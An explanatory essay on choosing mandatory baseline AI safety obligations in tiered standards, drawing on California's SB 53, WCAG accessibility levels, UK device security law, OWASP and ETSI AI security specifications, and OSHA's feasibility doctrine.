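# Which AI safety requirements should be mandatory baseline obligations in tiered standards

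## What does it mean for a requirement to be mandatory in a tiered standard?

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition used by ISO and IEC, two of the largest international standards bodies, also requires the document's writers to reach consensus and a recognised body to approve it (ISO/IEC, 2021). Engineers have long had standards for screw threads, pressure vessels and computer networks, but standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent.

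A tiered standard has a lowest level of requirements that everyone covered must meet and higher levels that are optional or bind only some. For several years, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models have tested those models for dangerous abilities, published some of the results and sometimes let outsiders check, largely by choice. Legislatures and standards bodies are now making some of these practices mandatory, and they have to decide which ones every such developer must carry out.

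### The basic terms of frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though each law draws the boundary differently. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning (text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The term lets lawmakers regulate the few firms whose models may bring new dangers while exempting smaller ones.

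A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers need such tests because a model's abilities emerge in training, and nobody can determine them from its design.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. Most of the twelve set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and attach safeguards to them. A framework is meant to establish what the company must do about a worrying test result before the result arrives and a release date depends on it.

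The framework is general. What a developer found in one particular model goes into a model report, the document that it publishes with the model to describe its tests and safeguards; companies usually call it a system card or model card. Without one, outsiders could hardly tell whether the developer had followed its own framework. (SB 53 has its own names for the two documents, "frontier AI framework" and "transparency report".)

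### Shall, should, may and can

Standards use a small set of verbs with fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as objectively verifiable criteria that a company must meet without deviation to claim conformance with the document. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible or that someone is able to do it. The committees that write European AI standards use the same vocabulary, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026).

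In the British government's security code for AI, the choice of verb determines whether a developer must meet a requirement to conform. Under provision 2.7, as it appears in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a developer that works with an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider follows the code. A developer that hires a provider without any assessment therefore fails to meet the code, but one that does the assessment, learns that the provider ignores the code and hires it anyway still conforms, because it has only gone against a recommendation.

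The meanings of "must" and "should" vary somewhat between standards communities. In internet standards, Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, treats "must" and "shall" as equivalents that mark an absolute requirement. ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as laws of nature, and the drafting note in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, allows the word only in direct quotation. Bradner expects anyone who departs from a "should" to have a valid reason and to have weighed the full implications first, whereas the ISO/IEC definition contains no such condition. A safety recommendation is therefore stronger under Bradner's definition, although neither definition requires anyone to show their reasons to an outsider.

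Drafters also divide the text of a standard into normative and informative parts. Normative text sets the scope of the document or contains its provisions; informative text helps the reader understand and use them. Provisions include recommendations and permissions as well as requirements, so not all normative text is mandatory. The division matters most for annexes. Suppose a normative clause reads "the developer shall test the model for cyber capability before release", and an informative annex lists five well-known test suites. A developer that tests for cyber capability in some other way before release has still met the requirement.

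### Mandatory for conformance and mandatory by law

A mandatory requirement is one that a company must meet if it wants to claim that it follows the standard. But according to ISO/IEC, a standard "does not in itself impose any obligation upon anyone to follow it". That obligation typically comes from a statute or a contract that refers to the standard.

A requirement can be mandatory within a standard that is itself voluntary. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is voluntary, but it also says companies need clarity about which "baseline security requirements" to implement. *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that no organisation has to adopt the code, but one that chooses to comply must follow every provision with a "shall" in it. ETSI's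 *A world first* (2026) presents a European standard, EN 304 223, as the first global one to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system. The word "minimum" can mislead here, because publication alone does not oblige any company to meet those requirements.

"Shall" works differently in a statute because a company cannot opt out. A developer that crosses the thresholds in SB 53 "shall" publish certain documents whether or not it wants to claim conformity, and violations carry civil penalties. Statutes can also contain recommendations. The California legislature wrote that a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, which has the same effect as "should" in a standard.

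The European Union makes wide use of harmonised standards, which fall between voluntary standards and statutes. These are standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding law. It can prove compliance in other ways, but that takes more work. A "shall" in a harmonised standard therefore has legal consequences, even though the standard is not itself law.

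### Three things that people call tiers

The word "tier" causes more confusion than "mandatory" because people use it for levels of requirement, classes of developer and depths of checking. An invented duty, *test the model for cyber capability before release*, will help to distinguish these three meanings.

Levels of requirement, or conformance tiers, are steps within a standard. To claim a tier, a company must meet every requirement in that tier and the ones below it. Website accessibility levels work this way. The hypothetical duty could go in the lowest tier unchanged. A middle tier might also require the developer to give the model software tools and repeated attempts, with its safeguards switched off, to find out what it can do at its best. The top tier might add a fresh test after every substantial update. A company that meets only the lowest tier can truthfully claim that tier, and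 it doesn't have to go higher unless a law or a customer requires it.

Coverage thresholds, based on computing power, revenue or another measure, sort developers into classes that they cannot choose for themselves. The wording of a duty stays the same, but the threshold determines which companies it binds. A legislature might require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to test for cyber capability before release, and only encourage other developers to do so. SB 53 has this structure, with different duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, stresses that this requirement is not limited to firms with over $500 million in revenue. Those larger firms must also summarize their assessments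 of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The assurance level is how thoroughly a developer's claims of compliance are checked. At the lowest level, the developer runs its cyber test and signs a statement that it did so. At a higher level, an independent assessor reads the test records, and at a higher level still, the assessor runs the test. The developer's obligation is the same at every level, a test before release. EU product law has similar levels, which Bisconti and Galisai describe as a set of routes from internal control up to full quality assurance with third-party involvement. But a legislature can also make admitting an outside assessor a requirement in its own right, which then needs a place among the levels of requirement like any other duty.

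Since the three scales move independently, a phrase such as "mandatory cyber testing" leaves most of the policy open. It could describe a law that requires every frontier developer to run a basic test and certify its own compliance, or one that requires three or four very large companies to submit their models to a government laboratory. Disputes about mandatory testing often confuse the scales. People who worry about start-ups are objecting to the coverage threshold, and raising it may be enough to satisfy them. If the objection is that companies can't be trusted to assess themselves, the remedy is a deeper assurance level, and a longer list of tests would not help.

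A baseline obligation here is a requirement that every covered developer must meet, with no choice of level. Under SB 53, for example, risk summaries are a baseline obligation for large frontier developers but are not required of other developers.

(There is a further use of the word. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to define "systemic risk tiers", which sort models by what they are capable of. These belong with the capability thresholds in safety frameworks: they help to settle which safeguards a given model needs.)

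### Why the choice of baseline is hard

A baseline can be too low to change anything. METR compared the twelve published frameworks, as they stood in December 2025, on nine elements. All twelve contain deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy, so a law that required only these would add nothing new to the twelve, at least on paper. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. A half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe, and requiring this effort would add something to the other five policies, which include those of xAI and NVIDIA. These figures cover only written policies, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its policy commits it to.

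Even an undemanding baseline is useful because it prevents companies from giving up what they already do, and it can bring stragglers into line. The California legislature justified SB 53 on similar grounds, saying that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

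Setting the baseline too high also causes problems. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of training data, much of which comes from third parties or from open collections with incomplete documentation. Requiring complete control over all of it would block legitimate development, but a standard that ignored data altogether would fail to secure trustworthy behaviour. If many covered developers cannot meet a requirement, the regulator can either punish them for it or choose not to enforce it. If the regulator repeatedly chooses not to enforce it, the requirement becomes little more than a recommendation.

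Experienced drafters therefore advise using mandatory requirements sparingly. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a German newsletter on standards for occupational safety, urge committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and to consider dropping it if it is not. Bradner would keep "must" for cases where systems could not otherwise work together or where behaviour could cause harm. Duties to test for dangerous capabilities seem to meet the harm condition. He also warns drafters not to use such words to impose a particular method where the choice of method does not matter, which is harder to satisfy. "Test for cyber capability" follows that warning and "run this named benchmark" may not, although the first is harder to enforce because it is vaguer.

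A high baseline burdens smaller developers most, because much of the cost of compliance does not shrink with the size of the company. This concern shaped SB 53, or at least the bill's opponents succeeded in narrowing it. Even an early version set no particular standards for developers' safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments made to meet objections removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, presumably to give competent auditors time to appear. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. In the final text, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation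 may then be necessary.

Leaving a doubtful requirement in an optional tier can put the companies that meet it at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose that a thorough cyber test takes three weeks. A developer that runs it releases its model three weeks after a rival that does not, and if customers cannot tell the difference, the delay wins it no extra sales. Both companies might prefer that everyone test, but each still has a reason to cut its own test short. A mandatory requirement removes that reason among the companies it covers, because they all face the same delay, but it does not bind rivals below the coverage threshold or outside the jurisdiction.

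Companies may keep testing even when it is optional, because they fear lawsuits or because large customers demand it. The risk that they will cut back on an optional practice probably depends on how visible the practice is to outsiders. Competitors and journalists notice within days if a developer stops publishing its model report, but hardly anyone outside the company will know if it cuts a test from three weeks to three days.

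## How have standards bodies and regulators chosen the lowest tier before?

Drafters in other fields have separated compulsory requirements from optional ones, and some have published their reasons. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, sorts its accessibility requirements into three levels. The British government took three of the thirteen principles in a voluntary code and made them legal duties for makers of internet-connected devices. Security standards for AI are newer, and their drafters have explained less about how they chose.

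### Levels A, AA and AAA

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out how to make web pages usable by people with disabilities. They consist of success criteria, which a page either meets or fails. W3C's working group has assigned each criterion to level A, AA or AAA, and the levels are cumulative.

Groves's *Understanding WCAG Level* describes two conditions a criterion must meet to get any level. It must address a barrier that affects people with disabilities proportionately more than other users, and people or software must be able to test the criterion with a high level of confidence. Because even AAA criteria must be testable, testability does not help decide which criteria belong in the lowest tier.

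W3C has also published some of the factors that its working group weighed when it chose between the levels. Wolberger (2024), in a message to a W3C mailing list, quotes five:

- whether the criterion is essential, meaning that if a page fails it, even assistive technology (such as a screen reader, which reads a page aloud) cannot make the content accessible
- whether all the websites and types of content that the criterion would apply to can satisfy it
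- whether the people who create the content could learn the necessary skills in a week's training or less
- whether the criterion would limit the look, feel or function of the page
- whether users have no workaround if the page fails the criterion

Level A includes the rule that images and other non-text content must have a text alternative. UT Southwestern, an American medical centre, gives this example in its guidance, along with the rule that visitors must be able to pause or stop audio that plays automatically for more than three seconds. Text alternatives are an understandable choice for the lowest level. Without one, a screen reader cannot convey a photograph to a blind visitor, who for most of the web's history had no other way to find out what it showed. Most writers can learn to describe images well within a week, and the descriptions do not change how the page looks to anyone else.

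Level AA requires normal text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background, as stated in the City of Bellevue's *ADA Title II WCAG 2.1 AA Requirements for Web and Mobile Content*. This restricts a designer's choice of colours, and visitors who struggle with pale text can sometimes override the colours in their browser. Either could explain why contrast is not at level A, but the published factors do not establish the reason.

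The AAA criterion on section headings requires authors to organise their content with headings, which Groves considers so easy that it is silly not to do it. Difficulty therefore cannot explain its place in the top tier. A more likely reason is that some content, such as a one-paragraph notice, has no sections to head. A 2005 draft of WCAG, which Groves reproduces, reserved its highest level for criteria that "are not applicable to all Web resources". If the final version kept that reasoning, a requirement can be useful and easy to meet but still unsuitable for the lowest tier because it does not apply to everyone.

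That explanation has to be a guess because, as Wolberger points out, W3C has published no rule that connects the factors to the levels. Groves complains that the working group has only listed what it considered, and in an informative rather than normative document. Earlier texts were clearer. The first version of WCAG, from 1999, gave each requirement a priority according to its effect on users. A developer "must" satisfy a requirement if some group would otherwise find it impossible to access the information, "should" if they would find it difficult, and "may" if they would find it somewhat difficult. The 2005 draft replaced these priorities with defined levels: a minimum that could reasonably apply to all web content, an enhanced level that could also involve changes to a page's design, and a level for additional improvements that did not suit all content. The final text of version 2 dropped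 those definitions and called A the lowest level and AAA the highest.

The working group abandoned the original scheme partly because it had come to believe that all of its criteria were essential for some people, which made them awkward to rank by importance. Groves adds that a ranking by user impact ignores cost and technical limits, which organisations have to consider. He also suspects that the boundaries between the levels are blurred, in which case a strict formula would misplace some criteria. But without a formula, someone who thinks that section headings belong at level A cannot show that W3C broke its own rule. That mattered little while the guidelines were voluntary, but legislators have since turned these levels into law.

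### Why the legal minimum is the middle level

American accessibility law generally requires conformance with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) at level AA, although level A is the lowest tier. Federal agencies must meet WCAG 2.0 at AA under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, according to Level Access' *Understanding U.S. Digital Accessibility Laws for Government Entities*. The Department of Justice chose WCAG 2.1 at AA for state and local governments in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The baseline obligation for these bodies therefore includes both the A and AA requirements.

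The five factors do not seem to have directly decided the choice of AA. A commentary in the National Law Review links it to the vast majority of earlier decisions and settlements, which suggests that lawyers and courts had made AA customary before the department wrote its rule. Similarly, in the private disputes Groves knows of, people sued because they could not complete a basic task on a website, and WCAG levels came up only when the parties settled. So the drafters of a standard do not fully control what becomes compulsory. If a committee puts an AI safety requirement in a middle tier, expecting it to stay optional, a legislature or a large customer may still adopt that tier as the minimum.

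The department assessed whether governments could afford to meet AA. It estimated $16.9 billion in implementation costs over the first three years and about $2 billion a year after that, against annual benefits of $5.3 billion once the rule was in full effect. For almost every type of government, the estimated cost was below 1 percent of revenue, and the department concluded that the rule would not be unduly burdensome. It held small governments to the same technical standard as large ones but gave them an extra year to meet it.

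On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice postponed its compliance dates. Its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives governments that serve 50,000 people or more until 26 April 2027, and smaller governments and special districts, such as water authorities, until 26 April 2028. Those dates were unchanged in late November 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) grants a similar delay to organisations that receive its funding. Those with fifteen or more employees have until 11 May 2027 and smaller ones until 10 May 2028, according to Mondaq's *Health And Human Services Follows Department Of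 Justice's Lead*. Both departments kept AA as the standard but are considering whether to reopen the substance of their rules.

The Department of Justice admitted that it had overestimated governments' staffing and technology. It had expected better tools to do much of the work of fixing inaccessible content, but generative AI could not yet do this reliably at scale, so staff would have to do more by hand. The department also objected that the official text of WCAG links to explanatory pages that can change without notice, which leaves governments unsure what they must do. And it could not relax the deadline by declining to enforce it, because American disability law lets private citizens sue.

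This episode shows that requirements that look easy individually can form a baseline that is too heavy as a whole, which W3C's factors did not address. The working group considered each criterion separately when it asked whether a person could learn to meet it in about a week. The law then applied all the A and AA criteria together to websites, mobile apps and documents, with exceptions for some older and third-party material. Course materials at colleges accounted for $5.5 billion of the estimated implementation costs, about a third of the total. A lecturer can learn to write text alternatives quickly, but the university still has to write them for thousands of slides, and describing equations and scientific diagrams takes more skill than describing photographs.

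Disability organisations dispute that the deadlines were infeasible. One told the government that the rule had already gone through 14 years of consideration and compromise, and that the original cost estimates were accurate. Higher Ed Dive's *Colleges get another year to comply with web accessibility deadlines* quotes Maria Town of the American Association of People with Disabilities, who said the department was "rewarding inaction with more time". It also cites a 2025 survey of about 229 members of a school public relations association, in which only 14 percent said their districts had finished or nearly finished the work. That figure is consistent with either account, because districts may have been unable to comply or may have put the work off until the deadline was close. The department relied mainly on letters from affected organisations and on its own observations, and it could not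 quantify the harm a year's delay would do to people with disabilities. Its decision is better evidence that regulators misjudge organisations' capacity to comply than that AA was the wrong level.

### Three duties from thirteen principles

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of thirteen security guidelines for internet-connected consumer devices, such as smart speakers, doorbells and baby monitors. ETSI turned the guidelines into a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. The government then made a small part of that material compulsory through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations. The official guidance, *Regulations*, lists three security requirements, in force since 29 April 2024. Manufacturers must not use universal default or easily guessed passwords. They must also publish information on how to report a security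 problem, and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

Even "three of thirteen" overstates how much became law. A slide presentation about the law, *PSTI (Product Security) regime*, matches the duties to four numbered provisions of the European standard: two on passwords, one on reporting and one on updates. The duty on updates is particularly narrow because it requires a manufacturer to state how long it will support a device but sets no minimum period.

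The slides also quote the reasons given by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject. The NCSC thought the top three principles would make the most fundamental difference to the vulnerability of consumer devices, were proportionate to the threats, and could apply to every device within the law's scope. It added that the remaining requirements would make "minimal difference" if people could not easily report vulnerabilities and users did not know whether their devices could still receive updates.

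That last reason concerns the order in which requirements become useful. Suppose a manufacturer encrypts the video from its doorbells, as a fuller set of requirements might demand, and a researcher discovers a flaw in the encryption. If she cannot find anyone at the company to tell, the flaw will probably remain and the encryption will do little good. This reasoning supports the duties on reporting and updates but not the one on passwords, which has to be justified by the size of its effect. There is some evidence that the effect is large. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study by outside researchers, cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that cracking weak passwords is one of the two most prominent ways to infect connected devices. But the NCSC's statement is an expert judgement and gives no figures to compare the thirteen principles.

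The claim that the requirements applied universally depended partly on which products the law covered. The government left out medical devices, smart meters, vehicle charge points and most computers, and in 2025 it exempted several classes of vehicle, mainly because other laws already imposed equivalent or stricter cyber security rules on them. A regulator can therefore make a requirement universal by narrowing the rule's scope as well as by choosing a simpler requirement.

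The British government did not wait until most manufacturers were already doing what it wanted. The researchers who worked for DSIT surveyed 33 manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024, shortly before the duties took effect, and asked whether they had introduced each requirement for all of their products:

| Duty | Already met for all products | Not relevant, according to the manufacturer |
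|---|---|---|
| Information on reporting security problems | 58% | 3% |
| Passwords | 52% | 18% |
| Minimum period of security updates | 27% | 21% |

The sample was small, and the researchers had approached 394 companies to get it. Some of those that declined were afraid of revealing that they did not comply, so the true rates may have been lower. With 33 answers, even a random sample would leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, which means that nobody can tell from this survey whether most of the industry met the password rule. The figure for updates is low enough to be informative. If one leaves out the companies that called the duty irrelevant to them, only about 35 percent of the rest had met it. (The government had settled on the duties before the survey began, so these numbers could not have influenced its choice. Since companies had already had some time to prepare,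 voluntary practice was presumably no more common when ministers made the decision.)

The researchers also looked for public evidence from 70 companies. About a third visibly provided the required information on reporting, well below the 58 percent in the survey. For nearly half of the 70 companies, the researchers could not establish whether the company had published relevant information about its update periods. Outsiders should be able to check whether a company has met a duty to publish, but even researchers dedicated to checking struggled to do so.

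Despite the low uptake, manufacturers generally described the duties as straightforward to implement. The exception was stating an update period for each product, which complex supply chains made difficult. At least 85 percent thought they were likely to meet each duty by the deadline. They were more worried about the rules around the duties. Some could not tell whether their products were in scope. Others were unsure what their statement of compliance had to contain, or feared having to scrap stock already in warehouses, because the law applied to anything still on sale.

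Three duties may well be too few. A device can satisfy all of them and still send personal data without encryption, and its manufacturer can lawfully promise a very short period of updates. The NCSC's reasoning explains why these duties should come first, but it does not justify stopping there. If the other principles achieve little without reporting and updates, they should achieve more once those are in place, which strengthens the case for requiring them. The government chose to start with a few duties and leave room for more, and the Act lets ministers update the list. Manufacturers told the researchers that they appreciated this phased approach, but they are not neutral judges of how much the law should require, since they would have to comply with it.

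### Security standards for AI

OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes guidance on software security, has released version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of 191 requirements in twelve chapters, from training data to monitoring. Much like W3C, OWASP wants every requirement to be verifiable, testable and implementable. It assigns each requirement to one of three levels. OWASP describes these as depths of assurance, but they are conformance tiers because they determine which requirements apply rather than who checks them.

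Level 1 contains essential controls for every AI system, including internal tools and low-risk applications. Level 2 is for customer-facing production systems and for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 adds advanced controls for critical infrastructure and other systems where sophisticated attackers are a concern. Organisations choose a target level based on their system's risk, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems.

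As with web accessibility, the sensible minimum for most users is above the lowest tier. Law and litigation largely brought this about in accessibility, whereas OWASP planned it, because its lowest tier has to suit an experimental chatbot that three employees use. A legislator who took level 1 of AISVS as the "essential baseline" and imposed it on the companies with the most capable models would require less of them than OWASP recommends for an ordinary commercial product. The lowest tier makes sense as a legal minimum only if the law covers roughly the same range of systems the drafters had in mind.

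OWASP's overview explains what each level is for but not why any particular requirement is at its level. One requirement, for example, is to verify that the credentials of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) rotate on a defined schedule. A small company with one agent could reasonably ask whether OWASP chose that requirement's level based on likely harm, the difficulty of the work or the quality of the available tools. For every requirement, a companion wiki lists the attacks it guards against, ways to verify it, and gaps such as immature tools. These are some of the facts a committee would need to assign levels on principle, but OWASP does not present them as its reasons for the levels it chose.

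ETSI's technical specification TS 104 223, published in April 2025, has no levels. It defines "baseline security requirements" for AI models and systems under thirteen principles, arranged by life-cycle phase from design to disposal. The same text applies to every developer who follows it, and the verb in each requirement shows whether it is compulsory. The specification is not meant for academics who build AI systems only for research and will never deploy them. The British device law limits its scope in a similar way.

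Although the specification has "baseline" in its title, it has no higher tier and, like any standard, binds nobody by itself. ETSI's introduction mentions existing good practice and "novel measures". The sources include guidance from governments and companies, among them a 2023 beta version of OpenAI's safety framework. The introduction gives no test for deciding which parts should bind everyone who conforms.

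Unexplained choices can still be good ones. Experienced engineers may agree that a control is basic without having a formula for deciding, and W3C's levels have been widely useful even though W3C doesn't explain how its factors determine them. Reasons matter more when a requirement is disputed or circumstances change. For example, if a committee records that it made a control optional because it was difficult, it will know to reconsider when better tools make the control easy.

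### Six tests for a compulsory requirement

Together, the cases suggest six tests for deciding whether a requirement belongs in the lowest, compulsory tier. None of the bodies described above uses the list in this form, and "referenceable" is a working label rather than an established term.

- Essential: without the requirement, serious harm would remain that nothing else prevents, or other requirements would lose most of their effect.
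- Universal: the requirement makes sense for every company and product that the rule covers.
- Feasible: every covered company can meet the compulsory requirements by the deadline, taking them all together.
- Within available skill: enough people have the competence to meet and check the requirement, or could acquire it in reasonable time.
- Referenceable: a law, contract or auditor can point to the requirement and mean one definite, checkable thing.
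- Proportionate: the cost of the requirement, including any limits on how companies design their products, is reasonable for the harm that it prevents.

A requirement that fails one of these tests does not always have to become optional. If it is not universal, the regulator can narrow the scope of the rule, as the British government did with medical devices. If it is not yet feasible, the regulator can set a later date, as the American departments did with AA. If its wording is vague, the regulator should redraft it; W3C requires even its optional criteria to be testable. A requirement that is not essential, or that costs more than it is worth, is a better candidate for a higher tier or for removal.

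A requirement does not have to be common practice to belong in the lowest tier. The British government made manufacturers publish update periods for their products even though only about a quarter of those surveyed did so for all their products. Widespread adoption is good evidence that a requirement is feasible, but if regulators always waited for it, companies could keep any practice out of the baseline by declining to adopt it.

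## When is a requirement feasible enough to be compulsory?

A baseline obligation has to be feasible for the companies it covers, but people use the word "feasible" in at least four ways. Take a duty to hire an outside firm each year to audit the developer's safety practices. Someone who calls this duty feasible might mean any of the following:

- Every covered developer is technically able to do it.
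- Every covered developer can afford it.
- At least one developer already does it.
- Nobody does it yet, but developers could do it by a certain date if they started now.

A requirement can be feasible in one of these senses but not the others. If a very large company already commissions such an audit, the audit is possible, but a company a fiftieth of its size may not be able to afford one. Even if no company commissions one today, all of them might be able to in two years. American courts have had to decide which meaning counts, because workplace safety law depends on the word "feasible".

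### The test for workplace safety rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits toxic material in the air at American workplaces. Its statute requires it to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that the statute does not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits. Under that reading, a rule can be feasible even if its critics think it costs too much for the harm it prevents, because that objection concerns proportionality, which is a separate test.

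*OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a 2016 note in the Harvard Law Review, explains that lower courts have divided feasibility into technological and economic parts. A limit is technologically feasible if the equipment to meet it is already in use, or if someone has conceived it and companies could refine and install it by the deadline. OSHA can therefore set a limit that no company has yet met. A limit is economically feasible if its costs are unlikely to threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry, even if they ruin some marginal firms.

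OSHA starts its economic analysis with the rule of thumb that an industry can afford a limit costing less than 1 percent of its revenue and less than 10 percent of its profits, and it looks more closely at industries above either threshold. When it regulated hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen used in pigments and metal plating, nine industries exceeded the revenue threshold and twenty-two exceeded the profit threshold. OSHA still found the limit affordable for all of them. In many of these industries, the costs came from rare welding or plating jobs that companies could stop doing.

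A rule can pass this test even if some companies cannot comply. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all five of industry's challenges to a rule on silica dust. The typical employer needed only a reasonable possibility of meeting the limit in most operations, according to *D.C. Circuit Rejects Industry Challenges to Silica Rule and Remands to OSHA*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. That standard suits an industry with hundreds of employers. If an AI law covers only five developers, there may be no typical one, and a rule that ruins one of them removes a fifth of the industry. A legislature would do better to check feasibility for each company.

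Feasibility can vary greatly between industries, as OSHA's limit on airborne lead of 50 micrograms per cubic metre shows. According to the D.C. Circuit (1991), a court found that OSHA had not adequately established feasibility for 38 industries and sent the question back to the agency. In the meantime, those industries could meet the limit partly with respirators, instead of relying only on ventilation and other changes to the workplace. OSHA concluded in late 1981 that the limit was feasible for all but nine of them. OSHA (1989) ruled on nine sectors and found the limit feasible for eight. The exception was foundries that cast metals other than iron, which had the technology to meet the limit but could not afford to. OSHA determined in *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1995) that makers of brass and bronze ingots could afford to meet a looser limit of 75 micrograms within six years.

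A regulator that finds a requirement infeasible for some companies can change the numerical limit or the deadline for them, or temporarily accept a substitute. If a developer cannot yet run a required test, an AI regulator could, for example, restrict the model's release to a small group of vetted customers until the developer can run it.

### Requirements that nobody can meet yet

Lawyers call a rule "technology-forcing" if industry must develop new technology to comply with it. The classic case is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by about 90 percent by the 1975 model year. No mass-produced car could do this at the time. Carmakers missed the deadline, and regulators and Congress postponed it more than once. But by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, and the industry eventually met the targets,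 so the requirement was feasible, though not by the original deadline.

Regulators could measure exhaust emissions long before anyone knew how to clean them up. Many AI risks have no comparable measure. A legislature could order developers to keep the annual chance of a catastrophe below one in a million by 2030, but nobody will know whether a developer has met that target without a credible way to estimate the chance. Technology-forcing rules are therefore more promising for safeguards whose results outsiders can observe, such as the time a team of experts needs to get past a model's refusals.

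### A hypothetical evaluation programme

Whether companies can afford a requirement depends on which companies it covers. In an invented example, a law requires developers to run an evaluation programme that costs $2 million a year. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the programme costs 0.4 percent of revenue, which is below OSHA's 1 percent line. For a developer with $10 million in revenue, it costs 20 percent. The cost equals 1 percent of revenue at $200 million, so if the law covered only developers with revenue above that amount, the programme would stay under the line for all of them. Without a revenue threshold, some developers could not afford the same requirement.

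The calculation changes if the cost recurs with every model. If the programme costs $2 million per model, the larger developer pays $12 million for six models a year, or 2.4 percent of its revenue.

Revenue is also a crude measure of what an AI company can pay. A start-up with $10 million in revenue may have raised far more from investors. If it plans to spend $200 million training one model, a $2 million evaluation adds 1 percent to that cost, and it would be odd to call that infeasible. OSHA's profit threshold works even less well here, because a company that makes a loss fails it however cheap the requirement is. A regulator would probably learn more by comparing the cost of a safeguard with the cost of developing the model.

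### What developers have put in writing

The easiest evidence of feasibility to collect is that some developer already does what a law would require, and published safety frameworks are the obvious place to look for it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. One criterion is whether the framework clearly states the maximum risk the company will accept, even if only in words. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent if it meets the criterion to the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more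 reviewed it.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the same weights. It was 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area of risk management | Median score | Composite of the best scores |
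|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, so low scores on governance may mean that AI companies have not adopted existing practices. In risk analysis, even the composite score is low, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods yet. If this is right, a legislature could require many governance practices soon, but it may need to set a later date for risk analysis requirements or apply them only at a higher tier.

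Other industries do not offer a model for every AI safety requirement. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. The standards have mature rules on matters such as top managers' responsibilities, but they rarely mention third-party testing, which some AI developers already describe in their frameworks.

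The 54 percent combines the best scores from different companies, so it doesn't show that any one company could reach that level tomorrow. Suppose there are three companies and three equally weighted criteria, and each company scores 90 percent on a different criterion and zero on the other two. Each company averages 30 percent and the composite is 90 percent, yet no company has committed to more than one of the practices. Nobody has shown that one company could carry out all three at once, or what that would cost. Website accessibility ran into this problem when the law imposed dozens of individually easy criteria together.

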